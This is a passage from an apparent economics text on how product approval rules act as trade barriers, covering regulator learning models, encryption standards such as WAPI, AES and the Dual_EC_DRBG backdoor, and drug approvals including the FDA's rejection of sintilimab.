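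Carpenter then assumes that some firms are more careful than others, and that the regulator learns how careful a firm is from its past products. The variance of this firm effect starts at 1 and falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, after nine approved products. Suppose that the danger of individual products also has a variance of 1 and that σ² is 2, with time in years. The regulator's starting uncertainty is then 1.1 for the familiar firm's next drug and 2 for a newcomer's. Setting S(t) to 1.1 for the newcomer gives a *t* of about 0.8, so the regulator needs about ten months of review to know as much about the newcomer's drug as it knew about the familiar firm's drug on the first day.

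A firm familiar to the regulator can keep some of its lead even if its safety record is slightly worse than average, as long as the drug is one the regulator approves early.

Early entrants also gain if, as Carpenter assumes, patients stop pressing for new drugs once they have one that works. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug helps half of them. A second drug that helps 80 percent would help only 40,000 of the remaining 50,000, fewer than the first drug did. The regulator is therefore under less pressure to approve the second drug and takes longer, unless it already expected the better drug to arrive soon. Early entrants have less of an advantage in fields where firms often submit new products.

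Regulators know less about newcomers, so the extra wait newcomers face isn't clearly protectionist in the sense of imposing excess costs. But a foreign firm with nine approvals at home still counts as a newcomer abroad, and the regulator could shorten the wait by studying the firm's home record.

Familiarity can also affect which mistakes a regulator makes. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models firms that know more about their products than the regulator does and decide when to submit them. In the model, when testing is short, the regulator is more likely to wrongly approve large firms' products, and wrongful rejections are concentrated among small firms. The pattern reverses when testing is long.

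### Telling the two accounts apart

Stigler advised economists to infer a rule's purpose from who benefits from it. Carpenter objected that large firms would benefit under a neutral regulator too, so their advantage alone does not prove capture. The two accounts differ in some of their predictions, though.

| Observation | If firms have captured the regulator | If the regulator is learning and guarding its reputation |
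|---|---|---|
| Large firms' lead, after allowing for past applications | Remains | Shrinks, perhaps to nothing |
| Spending on lobbying | Speeds approval | Makes little difference |
| Advantage of the first product in a market | Grows with the producers' political organisation | Grows with the consumers' political organisation |
| Firm's safety reputation | No clear prediction | Affects the speed of approval |

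Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested several of these predictions on 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. The FDA approved over 40 percent of the largest firms' drugs within 15 months, compared with 15 percent of small firms' drugs. The number of drugs a firm had previously submitted explained 30 to 55 percent of the large firms' lead. Familiarity and the politics of particular diseases together explained up to 70 percent.

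Foreign firms waited about two months less than American ones, and older firms waited longer than younger ones. Neither pattern fits a captured regulator. Lobbying had no consistent effect once the researchers controlled for past submissions.

These results favour Carpenter's account of how the FDA reviews drugs, but they don't rule out capture elsewhere. The researchers had lobbying figures only from 1997 onwards and applied them to the whole period. They also saw only the drugs that firms submitted, so they would have missed cases where influence over the rules discouraged firms from applying. Stigler's truck limits were an example of influence over rules. A regulator could apply such rules impartially to every applicant and still protect the firms that shaped them.

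The advantage of being first is a weaker guide. Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, shows that it can arise from capture or from consumer pressure. First entrants also don't always have an advantage. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) reports that the first medical device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in US review than later ones. The delay cost at least 7 percent of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. The first firm seems to bear the cost of the regulator learning about a new kind of device, and later firms benefit.

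### What restrictive standards do to exporters

*Product standards and margins of trade* (Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues, 2015) matched the export records of individual French firms to rules on food safety and on animal and plant health that other governments had raised as concerns at the WTO. Where such a rule applied, French firms were less likely to export, and those that did export sold less. Both effects were weaker for big firms, as we would expect if complying has a fixed cost that they can spread over more sales.

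Identifying the rules through complaints helps separate restrictive standards from harmless ones, which a simple count would mix together. But the results describe only rules bad enough that a government complained, so we can learn little from them about the average standard.

Large firms sometimes leave a market too. In *Let's try next door*, Fontagné and Orefice (2018) found that strict technical barriers to trade, such as product rules and testing requirements, drove exporters out. Firms that sold in many countries, which were also the more productive ones, were especially likely to leave because they could send their goods elsewhere. A demanding list can therefore remove a domestic industry's strongest foreign competitors, even though they could afford to comply.

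Economists often express the burden of such rules as a tariff equivalent, meaning the tariff that would reduce imports or raise prices by the same amount. For the medical monitor, the approval cost equalled 1 percent of the price for one firm and 50 percent for a smaller one. An average weighted by sales would be close to 1 percent, partly because the smaller firm sells nothing. Such averages therefore tend to understate the effect on newcomers.

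Peltzman made a similar calculation in the 1970s for the 1962 US requirement that drug makers prove their drugs effective. He concluded that it cost consumers as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescriptions. The figure depends heavily on how many of the drugs that never reached the market would have worked, which was the hardest thing for him to estimate.

Standards can also increase trade. Buyers trust an unfamiliar foreign product more if it meets a standard they know, and a maker can sell one design in all the countries that share a standard. Trade has generally grown between countries that adopted common standards. In the monitor example, a single approval for ten countries turned the small firm's $12 million loss into a $6 million profit without lowering the safety requirement.

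Firms outside the group benefit only if the shared approval is open to them. If the ten countries accept one another's certificates only for goods made within the group, an outside firm still pays for ten approvals and now competes with rivals that pay for one. Russia imposed such a restriction when it rejected certificates issued in Belarus for Ukrainian railway equipment.

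## Who writes the criteria: encryption standards

Foreign makers gain from a shared standard only if they can obtain it and meet it. A government can prevent that through the criteria it chooses for its approval list, without slow reviews, high fees or any mention of nationality. Several governments have done this with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Some require the use of their own ciphers, or methods of scrambling.

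### Performance criteria and design criteria

A performance criterion, such as the alarm ministry's 90-second limit, sets out what a product must achieve. A design criterion sets out how the maker must build it. If the ministry required every alarm to contain one particular sensor, that design criterion would exclude an equally fast alarm with a different sensor. The TBT agreement requires governments to prefer performance criteria where appropriate.

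Performance criteria are hard to write for encryption because no laboratory can measure how hard a cipher is to break. A weak cipher's output can look perfectly random, and the weakness can stay hidden until a mathematician finds a shortcut. The best evidence of strength is that many capable people have tried to break the cipher and failed. Two devices also need the same cipher to communicate. Authorities therefore usually approve ciphers by name, which is a design criterion. The effect on foreign makers depends on who chose the cipher and who may use it.

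### The Chinese wireless standard

In May 2003 China issued two security standards for wireless networks, which were to become compulsory on 1 December. According to *WAPI* (Rollins 2004), a case study by a US industry lobbyist, in November the government postponed the deadline to June 2004. Every wireless network device sold in China would then have to use a Chinese security system called WAPI instead of the one in the international Wi-Fi standard.

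China had a real security problem to solve. Researchers had broken Wi-Fi's original encryption in 2001. The industry released a stopgap in 2003, and the IEEE, which maintains the standard, ratified a full replacement on 24 June 2004, three weeks after China's new deadline.

However, WAPI's cipher was secret. In December 2003, eWeek's *Chinas Wi-Fi Security Stance Ruffling Feathers* reported that non-Chinese chip makers had received no details of it, although Intel said it was reviewing a copy of the specification. To get access, foreign firms had to negotiate with one of the Chinese companies the government had named. Internet News' *New China Security Fragments Wi-Fi Future* reported 11 such companies, while the legal scholar Cromer counted two dozen in *China's WAPI Policy* (2005).

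These companies were potential competitors of the firms that needed their permission, and they could charge a high price or ask for the foreign firm's technology in return. Netgear, a US maker of Wi-Fi equipment, formed an alliance with one of them, Legend, and its chief executive expected little trouble. Intel announced that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China, and Broadcom, another chip maker, also decided to stop selling there. *WAPI Overview*, in the Linux kernel documentation, records that volunteer programmers also could not add WAPI to the free operating system for several years because the cipher was classified.

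In March 2004, three members of the US cabinet wrote to a Chinese vice premier to object to China's requirement that wireless devices support WAPI, its own encryption standard. The Register (2004) reported that China dropped the requirement after a day of talks with US officials in April. China agreed to work through international standards bodies instead, but ISO later rejected WAPI, and China withdrew a second proposal in 2011.

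Cromer argued that the rule broke trade law because China should have used the existing international standard. This argument is weaker than it looks, since China had reason to distrust the encryption in that standard. Cromer's better argument is that even if China was entitled to insist on WAPI, the government could have licensed it to any manufacturer on equal terms. Making foreign firms go through their competitors did not make any network more secure, so that part of the burden was protectionist. China could also have required the 2003 stopgap until the replacement was ready.

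No WTO panel considered these arguments, because the two governments settled the matter by negotiation. China published the cipher in 2006, and ISO added it to an international standard in 2021 under its new name, SM4. Anyone can now build it into a product.

### From licences to certificates in China

WAPI was one part of a wider system. Regulations issued in 1999 allowed only approved firms to make or sell commercial encryption products in China and prohibited the sale of foreign ones. Foreign companies could, however, apply to import foreign-made products for their own use, according to the law firm Covington (2019). The government said in 2000 that the rules covered only products whose main function was encryption, which excluded mobile phones and web browsers.

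In 2007 China announced plans to require certification for 13 kinds of security product, including firewalls and smart cards. Foreign makers feared that they would have to give Chinese laboratories their source code, the readable text of their programs. Source code contains trade secrets, and a hostile reader can search it for weaknesses to attack. After the United States, the EU and Japan objected, China delayed the plan until May 2010 and limited it to government purchases.

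Inspecting source code is a reasonable way to look for hidden access, but inspectors don't need to keep a copy. Microsoft had agreed in 2003 to let Chinese officials examine the Windows source code under controlled conditions, so a milder arrangement was available.

The National People's Congress' *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in effect since January 2020, bars officials from demanding encryption firms' source code and requires the officials to keep trade secrets confidential. Carnegie Endowment (2021) judged that China had "considerably liberalized" commercial encryption, despite its general trend of favouring domestic technology. The government revised the 1999 regulations to match the law, effective July 2023.

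Most commercial encryption products no longer need a licence. Certification is mostly voluntary, but it remains compulsory for products that affect national security or the public interest. Operators of critical infrastructure must have their use of encryption assessed, and import controls and national security reviews remain. *Regulation and deregulation* (Chen, 2020) records that the authorities left the catalogue of products for certification and the detailed rules for later.

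Certification tests products against Chinese technical standards, and in practice firms need to support Chinese ciphers such as SM4. DIGITALEUROPE and ESIA (2019), two European industry groups, asked China to accept encryption regardless of where the underlying standard was developed. Unlike in 2003, a foreign firm can now obtain the Chinese ciphers and apply for a certificate, but it may still have to build a separate version of its product for China.

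### South Korea's list of ciphers

South Korean public bodies must use encryption modules (the components of a product that do the encrypting) validated by a national programme that the country's intelligence service supervises. For years the programme's approved ciphers for bulk data were Korean designs such as SEED, ARIA and LEA, and did not include AES, the cipher that most of the world uses. The US trade office repeatedly complained about this. Korea's security certification for cloud services has imposed a similar requirement.

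Korea had a good reason to design its own cipher. In the 1990s, US export controls limited the strength of encryption in American web browsers sold abroad, so Korean engineers developed SEED to protect online banking. The United States relaxed those controls in 2000, but by then Korean banks had built their sites around add-ons for Microsoft's Internet Explorer that supplied SEED. Customers had to keep using that browser for years, which left them more dependent on a foreign supplier.

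The Korean requirement restricts trade less than WAPI would have. It covers only the public sector, and the ciphers are published, so a foreign maker can add them without asking a competitor. But the maker must still write, test and maintain an extra version for one country. If AES is at least as secure as the Korean ciphers, the cost of this extra version is excess cost.

### The competition that produced AES

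The United States also approves ciphers by name, but it chose AES through an open competition. In 1997 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, invited anyone in the world to propose a replacement for its ageing standard cipher. It published the criteria in advance. Candidates had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks, support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, and run efficiently on many kinds of hardware. Designers had to publish their full method and, if they won, give up royalties.

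NIST accepted 15 candidates, ten of them from outside the United States, including one from a Korean company. It then invited anyone to attack them. Cryptographers found a weakness in Deutsche Telekom's entry almost as soon as its designers presented it at the first conference. NIST chose five finalists in 1999, and in 2000 it selected Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists from IBM and other US teams. Rijndael became AES in 2001, and from 2003 the US government allowed its agencies to protect classified information with it.

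The entry criteria were mostly performance criteria. Once NIST had picked a winner, AES became a design criterion, and US agencies could not substitute a cipher of equal strength. But foreign firms had been able to compete to write that criterion, and any firm could use AES without paying. As a result, the US criterion costs exporters less than the Korean one. A foreign maker that sells worldwide already supports AES but would add ARIA only for Korean customers.

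### How open review removed HAWK

NIST used the same method to find digital signatures that future quantum computers could not forge. A digital signature proves who sent a message. In 2022 NIST called for additional designs. One candidate, HAWK, came from an international team that included Léo Ducas, a cryptographer based in the Netherlands. It reached the third round after two years of expert review.

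In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The model discovered a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure that HAWK uses. For the smallest version, the work needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the security they had promised.

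HAWK's designers withdrew it rather than enlarge its keys, which would have made it too slow to compete. Ducas said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached results similar to the AI-assisted ones later the same week. NIST had not yet approved HAWK, so nobody had to replace it in a working product.

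Two years of open review had missed this weakness, so open review is not a guarantee. But the attack depended on a published design and earlier published work, which a secret cipher such as WAPI's would have lacked. The attack also shows why a cipher's strength is always provisional. HAWK met its security target against the best attacks known in June but missed it by the end of July, although its design had not changed.

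### Getting a US encryption module approved

To protect sensitive information, US agencies must use encryption modules validated under FIPS 140, the US standard for such modules. Containing AES is not enough for a program to qualify. The maker pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and reviewers from a joint US and Canadian programme check the laboratory's report. A certificate lasts five years. Only algorithms approved by NIST count, and agencies must treat data protected by any other method as unencrypted. ChaCha20, a respected cipher widely used in web browsers, has long been missing from the list. Since its designer is American, the omission is hard to explain as protection of domestic firms.

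Validation is expensive and has been very slow. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that it can easily cost more than $200,000. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues, a group of NIST staff and their partners, acknowledge that reviewers have struggled to keep pace with the volume of modules and the speed of software releases. In a presentation, Lawlor (2025), of the testing company Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in September 2025 and estimated that about 15 people were working on them.

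The wait for a reviewer has since fallen sharply. NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules on 30 November 2026. Of those shown, 13 were waiting for review to begin, and nine of the 13 had been waiting less than five weeks. The other four belonged to the Korean memory-chip maker SK hynix and had been waiting since 2025. The list doesn't give reasons for delays, and a review can't start until the laboratory has paid NIST's fee, so these four delays don't show discrimination. Samsung, another Korean firm, had modules under active review, as did the Chinese firms Hikvision and Feitian.

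The process still takes many months. Amazon waited at least 329 days in 2025 and 2026 for reviewers to start on one module, according to *FIPS 140 MIP entry* on the tracking site sec-certs. A module for the programming language Go, from the much smaller firm Geomys, waited at least 200 days. That module's successor waited only about 80 days in 2026, but in mid-November, nearly seven months after joining the list, the laboratory and reviewers were still resolving comments on it. The two cases from 2025 don't suggest that large domestic firms get through faster, but they are too few to settle the question.

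Delay can also reduce security. By the time the first Go module received its certificate in spring 2026, Geomys had already submitted the successor. The new version added a quantum-resistant signature method that NIST had standardised in 2024 (Geomys, *Go and FIPS 140 May update*, 2026). Agencies that had to use a certified version could not yet get that method from Geomys.

Modules approved under the previous version of the standard stopped qualifying for use in new systems after 21 September 2026, as NIST had warned in an earlier notice. A supplier still waiting for a certificate under the current version can therefore keep its existing government customers but cannot sell its older module for new systems.

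### The case for national ciphers

The best argument for China's and Korea's approach comes from a US standard. In 2006 NIST published four approved methods for generating random numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, probably contained a deliberate weakness.

The generator uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. It is easy to multiply a point by a number, but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. In each round the generator does two things:

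- It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point sQ.
- It uses the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to dQ and kept the number d. They could take the output point sQ and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives them the generator's next secret number, and so every later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each coordinate, so an eavesdropper must try 65,536 possibilities and check which one predicts the next output. An ordinary computer can do this quickly.

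Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out the danger in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone knew d, and nobody has since published it. In 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that the US National Security Agency had worked to weaken encryption standards and had written this one. NIST then advised against using the method and later withdrew it.

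The approval process made the problem worse. Makers could have removed the known danger by generating their own points, as the standard described, but they had to use NIST's published points to get FIPS 140 validation. ISO had also adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, so a country that followed the trade rule favouring international standards would have accepted it too. A government that rejected the method because it distrusted the United States would have been right.

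The Dual_EC_DRBG case justifies excluding that random-number method, but not excluding AES. The Belgian academics who designed AES published the reasons for their choices, and its internal table comes from a known formula, which leaves little room for a backdoor. Dual_EC_DRBG, unlike AES, had not won an open competition. NIST's three other random-number methods did not have its flaw, so a cautious government could have refused Dual_EC_DRBG and accepted the rest.

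Adopting a national cipher also only changes which government could hide a weakness. Unless outsiders can examine the design, foreign customers of a Chinese product have as much reason to worry about SM4 as Chinese customers have to worry about a US standard. Shumow and Ferguson could find the problem in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method, but they could not have examined WAPI's secret cipher.

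National ciphers may also receive less scrutiny. Alongside the HAWK attack, Anthropic reported new attacks on shortened versions of AES and of Korea's LEA, which researchers use to judge the full cipher's safety margin. The best known attack of its kind on 7 of AES's 10 rounds became 200 to 800 times faster but is still wholly impractical. Attacking 13 of LEA's 24 rounds used to require about 2⁹⁸ pairs of encrypted messages. It now requires fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Both full ciphers are still secure, but the size of the improvement against LEA suggests that experts had studied it much less closely than AES.

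Distrust of foreign standards gives a government good reason to keep its own cipher for state secrets, and few exporters expect to sell in that market. For other uses, it could publish its cipher and accept products that use either that or AES. Where the risk justifies more, it could require both, with separate keys, so that an eavesdropper would have to break both ciphers. Requiring both would still cost foreign makers money, but it would add security, and no maker would need a competitor's permission to comply.

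Publishing a method is not enough if the authority ignores what reviewers find. Dual_EC_DRBG stayed on the US approved list for six years after the 2007 warning, and some products still used it after that. In 2015 the US network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that intruders had altered its firewall code. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced the point Q with their own, which would have let them read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect.

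## Whose test results count: medicines

Anyone can test a cipher with a published design anywhere, but the evidence for a medicine comes from patients who live in a particular country and go to its hospitals. A regulator therefore has to decide whether results from another country's patients are good enough for its own patients. If not, a foreign company must run its trials again or stay out of the market.

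### How a medicine gets onto the list

A company may sell a new drug in the United States only after the FDA approves it. The company first tests the drug on cells and animals, then on people in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers usually give it to a few dozen healthy volunteers to find a tolerable dose. In Phase 2, they give it to at most a few hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase 3, they randomly assign hundreds or thousands of patients to the new drug or a comparison treatment.

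The company then sends the FDA a dossier with the results, the proposed label and a description of the factory. FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians check the data, normally over 10 to 12 months, and inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. The company pays part of the cost of this review through a fee, which was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026 for an application with new clinical data. A small firm can get the fee waived for its first drug.

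The maker of a generic, a copy of a drug whose patent has expired, has to show bioequivalence rather than repeat the original drug's trials. Bioequivalence means that the copy delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood at about the same rate. A study of a few dozen volunteers is usually enough to show this.

A government can burden foreign makers at several of these steps by refusing foreign trial results, sending its own inspectors to factories that other inspectors have already passed, or reviewing domestic applications first.

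### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Few of them were American, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate and held up the US application.

Kelsey could do this under a 1938 law that already required evidence of safety, but an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. After the scandal, Congress passed a 1962 law that required the FDA's explicit approval. It also required companies to prove through well-controlled trials that a drug works, which had little to do with thalidomide's dangers.

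Sam Peltzman published a study of the law's effects in 1973. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole drop to the law.

Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had fallen in other countries too. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that a drug worked. Over the 1960s, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, the US law accounts for the remaining fall, about twofold.

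Measuring the law's harm by the drop in new drugs also counts useless drugs as losses. The FDA later had experts review about 3,400 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and judged about 1,050 of them ineffective. The law probably kept some good drugs off the market, but fewer than Peltzman's figures suggest.

### Japanese and Chinese demands for local patients

Japan used to require foreign companies to repeat most of their human trials on Japanese patients. The rule had some medical basis, because about a fifth of Japanese people, compared with a few percent of white Europeans, have genes that make them break down certain drugs slowly, so a standard dose can leave too much in their blood. But Japan also applied the rule to drugs that work the same way in everyone. Companies that expected modest sales in Japan often sought approval late or not at all.

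In 1998 the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, published a guideline on foreign data known as E5. *FDA Opening Remarks* (Singh, 2022), a presentation by the head of one of the FDA's cancer divisions and colleagues, explains the method. The regulator first considers whether the foreign trials meet its own standards, including the choice of comparison treatment. It then considers whether the drug's effects could change because of ethnic factors, which may be intrinsic, such as genes, or extrinsic, such as diet and medical practice. If so, it may ask for a bridging study, a smaller local trial that checks whether the foreign results apply there.

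Suppose a foreign trial of 1,000 patients shows that a drug lowers blood pressure. If a bridging study of 150 Japanese patients then shows that the same dose lowers it by the same amount, the company would not have to recruit another 850 for a full trial in Japan.

Bridging did not remove Japan's delays by itself. In 2006 new drugs still reached Japan about two and a half years later than the United States. Companies applied about a year and a half later, and Japanese officials took about a year longer to review the applications. The government hired more than 200 additional reviewers and largely eliminated the extra review time. But in 2023 the health ministry counted 143 drugs that US or European regulators had approved in recent years and Japan had not. No company had even begun developing 86 of these in Japan, and more than half of the 86 came from start-ups. This would make sense if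 local trials are a fixed cost, which small firms find hardest to recover. In December 2023 Japan relaxed its requirement for a separate early trial on Japanese volunteers before Japan could join an international trial.

China had longer delays. It used to require a local trial for most imported drugs, and often would not let a company start one until the drug was well advanced abroad. Merck began selling its first vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, in the United States in 2006 but could not sell it in China until 2017. In October 2017 China announced that it would accept foreign trial data, and in July 2018 it issued detailed rules under which officials can accept the data in full, ask for additional local evidence, or reject them. Merck's newer HPV vaccine reached China in April 2018, a little over three years after its US approval. In March 2019 China approved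 Merck's cancer drug pembrolizumab, combined with chemotherapy for lung cancer, seven months after full US approval. These are prominent products from one large company, so smaller firms may not have gained as much.

Singh thinks bridging itself delayed access to important drugs, because companies finished a trial in one region before starting another. A 2017 ICH guideline, E17, therefore recommends multiregional trials instead, which enrol patients in several parts of the world at once. Such trials reduce duplication, but a company needs partners and hospitals in many countries to run them.

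### The sintilimab application

Sintilimab is a PD-1 inhibitor, a cancer drug that releases a brake on the immune system so it can attack tumours. The Chinese company Innovent developed it, and Innovent's US partner, Eli Lilly, wanted to sell it in the United States for a common form of advanced lung cancer. The main evidence came from ORIENT-11, a trial of 397 patients, all in China. All of them received chemotherapy, two-thirds with sintilimab and the rest with a placebo. According to Singh, the median time before a patient's cancer grew or the patient died was 8.9 months with sintilimab and 5.0 months without it. At any given time, patients on sintilimab faced about half the risk of either event.

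US rules let the FDA approve a drug based on foreign data alone under three conditions. The data must apply to American patients and medical practice, competent investigators must have run the trials, and the FDA must be able to check the data. The FDA may apply these conditions flexibly, for example to drugs for rare diseases.

On 10 February 2022 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers whether the companies should have to run further trials to show that the results applied to Americans. The committee voted 14 to 1 that they should (transcript, FDA, *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Meeting*, 2022). In March the FDA rejected the application (Healio, *FDA rejects sintilimab with chemotherapy for nonsmall cell lung cancer*, 2022) and recommended a multiregional trial comparing the drug with the treatment that American patients already received.

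### The medical objections

Few of the advisers doubted that sintilimab worked, and even Anthony Sung, who voted for further trials, said that it probably did. The FDA's main concern was whether it worked as well as pembrolizumab, which American doctors were already giving with chemotherapy. Adding pembrolizumab had cut the risk of death by about half compared with chemotherapy alone. Innovent enrolled its first patient three days after the FDA gave pembrolizumab full approval for this use in August 2018, yet its trial compared sintilimab only with chemotherapy. A drug with half of pembrolizumab's benefit might also have beaten chemotherapy, and patients who took it instead of pembrolizumab could have lost months of life.

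The trial also measured how long patients lived without their cancer growing, but most of the FDA's approvals in this field rested on how long patients lived overall. Innovent collected overall survival figures but had not planned a formal test of them. Without a plan made in advance, a company can analyse its data at several dates and report the result that looks best.

The FDA objected that the patients differed from Americans with the disease. Singh compares them with US patients and with the trial that won approval for pembrolizumab:

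| | US patients | Pembrolizumab trial | Sintilimab trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | – | 16 | 1 |
| White | about 79% | 94% | 0% |
| Black | about 15% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Asian | about 6% | 2.9% | 100% |
| Male | about 50% | 59% | 76% |
| Current or former smokers | about 85% | 88% | 65% |
| Median age | about 70 | 64 | 61 |

The difference in smoking matters because smokers' tumours can respond differently to these drugs. The racial comparison supports the FDA less strongly, since the pembrolizumab trial included only about 14 Black patients. The companies' modelling also found no important difference in how Chinese and white patients' bodies handled sintilimab, although they had data on only 39 US patients, none with this cancer.

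Richard Pazdur, the head of the FDA's cancer centre, questioned the reliability of Chinese data. In 2016 China's own regulator had reported that 80 percent of the trial data it examined were fraudulent or substandard. Innovent answered that China had since made such fraud a crime, and that at least half of the sites in the ORIENT-11 trial had taken part in research that led to FDA approvals. Nobody presented evidence of fraud in the trial.

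The trial also had an ethical problem. Innovent enrolled 84 patients after China had approved pembrolizumab for their disease, and did not update the consent form to mention the approval. Innovent replied that only about 30 Chinese hospitals could prescribe the drug, which cost more than half a million yuan a year, and that the form left it to doctors to discuss alternatives.

### Was the rejection protectionist?

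Suspicion of protectionism began with the price. *Availability and Affordability of Oncology Drugs in 2012-2021* puts a year of sintilimab at about $42,000 in China and a year of pembrolizumab at about $173,000 in the United States. Lilly could have charged 40 percent less than the US price of pembrolizumab and still collected about $104,000 a year per patient, two and a half times the Chinese price of sintilimab. Medical Xpress reported in *FDA panel rejects Lilly's cancer drug tested only in China* (2022) that one expert didn't believe Lilly wanted to lower prices and suggested it start by cutting the prices of its existing cancer drugs by 40 percent.

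The FDA also seemed to have changed its mind. In 2019 Pazdur said that cheaper Chinese drugs of this kind "could potentially be a great thing for everyone", according to the medical news site the limbic. In 2022 he told the advisers that the field had changed, with at least seven more lung cancer approvals and longer follow-up of patients on pembrolizumab. However, BioCentury's *FDA slams window on China-only data* (2022) reported that the FDA said it was making an example of sintilimab to deter similar applications. Singh counted at least 25 cancer drug programmes that had run trials only in China.

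Jorge Nieva, a lung cancer specialist, cast the only vote against further trials. He argued that the approved drugs had also won approval by beating chemotherapy, and that insisting on multiregional trials created "unnecessary barriers to entry" for small firms and middle-income countries. He thought more competition would lower prices and do more for fairness than diverse trials would. His employer received over $300,000 a year in research funding from competitors of Lilly and Innovent, so his vote did not serve its interest.

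The FDA had told the advisers to ignore price and competition, which the law does not let the agency consider. Singh also told them there was no urgency, since patients already had effective drugs. That reasoning does not treat being unable to afford pembrolizumab as an unmet need.

Two later decisions help show which objections mattered. In November 2022 the FDA approved cemiplimab, a PD-1 inhibitor from the US company Regeneron, with chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer. Regeneron had also compared its drug with chemotherapy alone, and had run the trial in ten countries outside the United States. But it had enrolled patients in several regions and planned a formal test of survival. In October 2023 the FDA approved toripalimab, a Chinese PD-1 inhibitor, for a rare cancer of the upper throat. The trials took place entirely in Asia, but no similar drug had approval for that cancer. At the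 2022 hearing, FDA officials had named this cancer as a case where they might be flexible.

The FDA's approval of toripalimab and Lilly's role as a US partner in the sintilimab application both count against the idea that the FDA wanted to keep out Chinese drugs. The FDA had a genuine medical reason to demand survival evidence, and Regeneron had met that demand. The objection to the comparison treatment looks inconsistent, because the FDA accepted the same comparison from Regeneron a few months later. The strongest argument that the FDA's position was protectionist, in the sense of imposing excess cost, is the size of the new trial.

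The advisers discussed a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The companies estimated that recruiting patients would take about seven years. The margin depends on how much of the existing drug's benefit the new drug must keep. Suppose pembrolizumab adds 12 months of life. If sintilimab must keep at least half of that, the trial has to rule out a loss of 6 months; if it must keep only a quarter, 9 months. As the margin widens, the number of patients needed falls roughly with its square. The second trial would therefore need about (6/9)², or 44 percent, as many patients, but would give patients less assurance.

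Pazdur said the FDA could consider a looser margin. Another adviser, Christopher Lieu, suggested a smaller trial in a more diverse group that measured the time until the cancer grew. That trial might have settled the question about American patients at much lower cost, but not whether sintilimab extended life as much as pembrolizumab did. The record therefore justifies demanding more evidence, but not a general rule against trials from one country. It doesn't show that the FDA intended to protect American firms, although the established sellers, most of them American, avoided competition from a cheaper drug.

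### Recognising each other's factory inspections

Regulators can share factory inspections more easily than trial results, because whether a factory is clean and keeps accurate records doesn't depend on who the patients are. Even so, the United States and the EU took two decades to agree to share inspections. They signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that gave them three years to compare their inspection systems, but they never put the section on medicines into effect. The FDA would have had to assess each EU country's inspectors separately, and it had little reason to hurry.

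Congress gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspectors in 2012, and FDA staff began observing audits of EU inspectorates in 2014. The US and EU revised their mutual recognition agreement in 2017. The FDA recognised eight countries' inspectors that November and the last EU country's in July 2019. Governments that want their AI testing institutes to accept one another's results may face a similarly slow process of assessing each institute first.

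Since then, the FDA and EU authorities have mostly relied on each other's inspections of domestic factories, which frees inspectors to visit factories elsewhere. EU importers also no longer have to retest every batch of medicine made in the United States. When the pandemic stopped most of the FDA's foreign inspections in 2020, the agency could still use European reports. The agreement does not cover approval, so a company still submits a dossier to each side.

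### The World Health Organization's shared list

Many poor countries can't afford to assess every medicine themselves. Since 2001 the World Health Organization (WHO) has run a prequalification programme for medicines, initially for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A manufacturer submits a dossier on quality and bioequivalence, assessors from several countries' regulators examine it, and inspectors visit the factory. UN agencies and international donors use the resulting list to decide which medicines they may buy.

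WHO prequalification lets a generic maker have its product checked once for many buyers. Indian firms benefited most, supplying more than 80 percent of the HIV drugs that donors bought for poorer countries in the mid-2000s. A year's HIV treatment cost over $10,000 per patient in 2000 and now costs less than $100. Competition and large donor orders drove the price down, but donors could buy from unfamiliar makers partly because the WHO had checked them.

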